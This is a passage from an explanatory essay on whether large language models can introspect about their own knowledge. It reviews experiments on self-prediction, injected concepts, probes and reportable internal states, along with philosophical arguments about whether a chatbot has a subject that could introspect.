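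Both tests concern third parties' beliefs, where models had already improved most. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study (2025), a false belief held by someone else ("Mary believes that…") reduced accuracy by 15.5% in models older than GPT-4o, but by only 1.6% in GPT-4o and later models. When the belief was the user's own, older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge it if it was false than if it was true, and newer models were still 34.3% less likely. Good results on other people's beliefs are therefore weak evidence that the latest assistants would correctly tell Carl what he believes.

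## Whether a model's reports about its knowledge are introspection

When an assistant says it knows the capital of Australia, it may be reporting on its hidden states, or it may only be producing words that usually follow such a question. The accuracy of the report doesn't show which, because a report can be right without introspection (the observation of one's own mental states).

### What would count as introspection

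Researchers use the word for at least three things, each stricter than the one before:

- **Accurate self-description.** What the model says about itself is true.
- **Privileged access.** The report draws on information about the model's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.
- **Second-order monitoring.** One process in the model keeps track of another, as when a person notices that a name came to mind slowly.

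A model can describe itself accurately simply because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models.

A model can also predict its own success without introspection. Suppose an assistant answers 50 questions about the capitals of large countries, getting 45 right, and 50 about minor Babylonian officials, getting 10 right. If it says "I know" to every question about a capital and "I don't know" to the rest, it says "I know" for 82% of the questions it gets right (45 of 55) and 11% of those it gets wrong (5 of 45). That gives an AUROC of 0.85, close to the 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues' largest model reached on trivia. Anyone who read the questions could have made the same predictions by expecting capitals to be easier.

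Evidence of privileged access therefore has to include a comparison with an outsider. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the condition using mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much *a* reveals about *b*. Write *t* for a text, *h(t)* for the hidden states the model computes from it, and *y* for whatever the model has to report about those states. The condition is that

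I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high.

No unaltered model can meet this condition if it is taken literally. The model's weights are fixed, so the text determines the hidden states, which determine *y*. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough time could always work out *y* from the text. The condition makes sense only if it concerns what an outsider can work out in practice. Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues (2025) make this explicit by requiring a model's reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

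Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires more than privileged access. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on hidden states its users can't see, but nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a computation that takes another computation in the same system as its input. Psychologists have evidence that people monitor their own thinking in this way. Two people can be equally accurate while one is much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and disrupting certain areas at the front of the brain can make confidence less accurate without making the answers worse.

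### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), an early test of privileged access, Felix Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the country they would add to a list. They trained one model to make these predictions about itself and a second model to make them about the first, using the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own replies better than the second did. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

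A model could do this by working out which country it would name and taking the second letter, without observing its hidden states. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Similarly, in Das and Salow's account, Ana finds out whether she knows the capital of Australia by thinking about Australia rather than by inspecting her mind.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise two other problems with Binder's result. Binder's models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants can introspect. One model may also predict another badly just because the two are different, as a person may predict a stranger's reply less well than a sibling's.

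To deal with the second problem, Song and colleagues compared near-twins among 21 models with published weights, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some differed only in the random numbers that started their training. In one experiment, the researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", in two ways:

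- **Directly**, from the probabilities the model gives the sentences: log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).
- **By asking**, for example, which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies.

If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

Models usually preferred the correct sentence in both their replies and their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed most, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Replies and probabilities matched somewhat better between more similar models, but a model's replies showed no extra match with its own probabilities.

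A second experiment used a simpler task, choosing the better next word, with 4,000 items. Half came from Wikipedia and recent news, and half were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer that all the models could have learned. The researchers again found no sign of privileged access.

However, neither task asked a model about itself. A person who habitually says "between you and I" may still correctly answer "between you and me" when asked which is better English. The experiments are good evidence that asking a model about language doesn't reveal the probabilities it uses to produce language, but weaker evidence that it couldn't report those probabilities if asked for them. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

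### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested introspection by changing a model's hidden states and checking whether its reports changed to match. The main experiment has three steps:

1. Record the hidden states while the model reads a text with some feature, such as being all in capitals, and subtract those for a similar text without it. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and that in some trials nothing will happen.
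3. Add the numbers to the hidden states, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection made from capital letters and connected it with loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

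A model's claim to detect an injection is therefore strong evidence that there was one. Even if the true rate of false claims were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with seeing none in 100 trials, correct reports would be over six times as common as false alarms. A denial is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because the models missed or failed to name about four injections in five.

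The experiment meets the condition for privileged access as literally stated, because the prompt is the same with or without an injection. The model also reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

A sceptic can object that the injection just pushes the model to talk about a concept, and that claiming to detect a thought is a natural way to start. Lindsey replies that the model must first answer a yes-or-no question, and that to say "yes" only when there is an injection, it must in some way have registered something unusual. He accepts that this is indirect evidence of monitoring, and calls the ability highly unreliable. He also warns that the model may invent other details, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense", much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers invented reasons for choosing stockings.

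Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large models with published weights, but found that the models could often detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things, and Singh and colleagues give "apple" as an example.

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns a model's earlier intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states from just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier hidden states.

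### Changes inside the model and odd prompts

A model that detects an injection might be responding to anything unusual, whether in its hidden states or in its prompt. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the hidden states alone but put sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt. They used models with published weights because nobody outside Anthropic can alter the hidden states of the Claude models Lindsey used.

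When Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had to choose between "injected" and "nothing happened", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair share of the injections and making few false claims in ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt was odd. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injected" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported any interference in either version.

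These results show that a model can succeed on the original test without distinguishing its own states from its input. It is less clear how far they apply to Claude. Llama did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections usually worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. A change so near the input may be almost equivalent to a change in the text. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy out a sentence while naming a concept injected at the same words, so they can distinguish their own states from their input in some cases.

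The three-way test may also be too strict. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce nearly the same hidden states as an injection, in which case even a perfect monitor of those states couldn't tell the two apart.

### Labels that an outsider can predict

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences with labels based on its own hidden states, and asked it to label new sentences. Some sentences described a moral wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her, and others something harmless. The labels came from a probe trained to detect moral wrongs in the hidden states.

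A model could learn these labels just by judging which acts are wrong. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe, so the probe's readings no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. This undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't show that models can't introspect. The new labels depended on an arbitrary pattern of numbers. People can say when they feel unsure, but they couldn't report an arbitrary pattern of activity in their neurons either.

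Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a fact a model has learned and a false claim in its prompt. For example, the prompt might give evidence that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the hidden states favoured "Paris" and "Rome", divided each strength into three levels, and had the model predict the level after seeing 30 examples.

Singh and colleagues trained a probe to make the same predictions from the names alone ("France" and "Rome" in this example). The probe used only the numbers that stand for each name before the model processes the name, so it had no information about how the model handled the conflict. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

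| Model and what is predicted | Always choosing the commonest level | The model's own predictions | Probe given two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the learned fact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the false claim | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the learned fact | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the false claim | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

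The probe did at least as well as the model in every case, so the model's success is not evidence of privileged access. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from 450 examples and the model saw only 30. The model also had little success, since neither it nor this probe beat the simplest guess about the strength of the false claim.

### How the reports arise

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a separate monitoring process, so researchers have begun to look for one inside models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how models detect injected concepts. The models detected them with moderate success and never falsely claimed to detect one. Detection was strongest in models with assistant training, which suggests that predicting text does not by itself produce the ability. It depended on MLPs that respond to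 many kinds of unusual activity. Some features carried evidence that something was wrong, and others acted as gates.

Macar and colleagues also made detection more frequent. Disabling the patterns of activity involved in refusals improved it by about 50%, and adding a trained list of numbers to the hidden states improved it by about 75%. Singh and colleagues, who describe the experiment in Gemma-3-27B, report that the added numbers left most of the underlying computation intact. The model had apparently registered many injections that it did not report. Similarly, Villuri and colleagues' smallest model contained information about logical validity but answered "yes" to everything.

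This mechanism is more than a tendency to repeat an injected word. But Singh and colleagues point out that the signal might come from ordinary processing that responds to odd inputs, not from a process that monitors the model. Researchers could test between these explanations by looking for a change that impairs a model's reports about its processing without affecting the processing itself.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines which internal states a model can put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper's method measures how each pattern of activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts. The method identifies concepts the model is ready to express, even if it hasn't yet done so. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene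 and Naccache, 2026) describes the result as a set of reportable states in a band of intermediate layers.

The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and reasoning. If they are right, a probe can find information in a model that the model can't report. That might help explain why the models in Gekhman and colleagues' study never gave some answers that a probe ranked first. But a state can be available for report without anything monitoring it, so a model could be ready to say "Canberra" without having registered that it *knows* the capital.

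### From injected thoughts to knowledge

Injection experiments don't test whether a model can tell what it knows. A model might detect an injected thought about bread without having any special information about whether it has stored the capital of Australia.

The closest evidence on this question comes from the experiment in which activating certain features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. Whether the model answered depended on an internal state, which satisfies a condition that Lindsey calls grounding. But that state seems to respond to familiar names, so a grounded report of knowledge can still be false.

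Fu and colleagues found that models usually judge themselves slightly worse after learning new facts. This also suggests that models don't detect their stored facts directly.

In a stronger test, researchers would teach two copies of a model different facts and have each copy predict which questions it and the other copy would answer correctly. An outsider who saw only the questions would have no reason to expect different results from the two copies. If each copy predicted its own answers better than the other's, without having seen a list of what it was taught, that would be good evidence of privileged access to its own knowledge.

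### Whether there is anyone to introspect

Some philosophers think that no experiment of this kind could show introspection. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, criticises what she calls the lightweight account, according to which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She argues that introspection needs a subject who has the states and knows them as their own:

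1. Introspection takes time, so the same subject must exist throughout.
2. A subject persists only if the right psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, link its earlier and later states.
3. A chatbot's only link between one reply and the next is a record of the conversation, which the program feeds back to the model each time. Different computers may even process different parts of it.
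4. A text record isn't the right kind of connection.
5. Therefore a chatbot has no persisting subject and can't introspect.

She compares a chatbot that talks about its feelings to a character in a novel who keeps a diary. The character isn't introspecting, however introspective the diary seems.

Zakharova considers the reply that a subject existing only for a moment could still introspect. A person with severe amnesia can say that they are hungry even if they will soon forget saying so. The "bread" experiment also counts against step 3, at least within a conversation, because the model's answer depended on earlier hidden states that the text did not record. A defender of the argument can still say that this is far less than the connections across a person's life. The dispute is then about how much continuity introspection needs, which the experiments can't settle.

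Zakharova next argues that models' reports lack what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification, because the reports rest on public text. Introspective reports have this immunity. If I notice hunger by introspection, for example, I may be wrong about whether it is hunger, but it makes no sense to wonder whether the hungry person is me. The argument does not depend on a persisting subject.

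Zakharova's main example is an experiment in which Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) had a model write something and then estimate its own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model was sometimes correct. But anyone can infer a high temperature from wild, rambling prose, whether or not they wrote it. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than another model's. Song, Lederman and colleagues made such a comparison and found no advantage.

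This objection is convincing for temperature but not for injected concepts, where the model can't infer the answer from the text. Even there, a model can be wrong about what is its own, as in the "bread" experiment, where Lindsey led the model to accept a word that he had written as one it had chosen. But the model was wrong about who chose the word, not about whose state it was reporting, so this isn't clearly the kind of error that philosophers say introspection rules out.

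Zakharova's last argument is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A smart heating system measures each room's temperature, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Defenders of the lightweight account can reply that room temperatures aren't mental states. She answers that the monitoring could work the same way whether or not the monitored states are mental, so the account doesn't explain what is special about introspection. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's "I know", since a heating system's reports can be reliable too.

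### Whether people would pass the same tests

The human feeling of knowing would fail some of these tests too. In the studies by Koriat and by Nelson and colleagues, predictions based on information available to an observer did at least as well as people's own feelings. By the standard Singh and colleagues apply to models, those people showed no privileged access.

Requiring self-reports to beat an outsider's predictions is too harsh a test, for people and models alike, because someone can have private information and still predict less accurately than an observer with better public information. A fairer test is whether adding the self-report improves the outsider's prediction. People probably pass it by a small margin, since Nelson and colleagues also found that a person's own feelings were more accurate than the average feelings of others. The experiments with probes don't show whether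 a model would pass, because they don't test whether adding the model's predictions to the probe's improves accuracy.

People do better on the requirement of second-order monitoring, since there is evidence that disrupting the brain can impair confidence without impairing performance. But if Koriat is right that this monitoring relies on cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, then people have privileged access only to those cues, not to whether the answer is right.

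Singh and colleagues note that some philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, think people learn about their own minds by inference, much as they learn about other people's. They set aside this weaker notion of introspection because it is easy to satisfy and claims about model introspection usually suggest something stronger. But Koriat's evidence suggests that people's feelings of knowing don't count as introspection if the word means directly detecting what one knows. If it includes inference from private cues, those feelings do count, and models' reports might too, provided they depend on how the model processes a question and not only on how the question looks.
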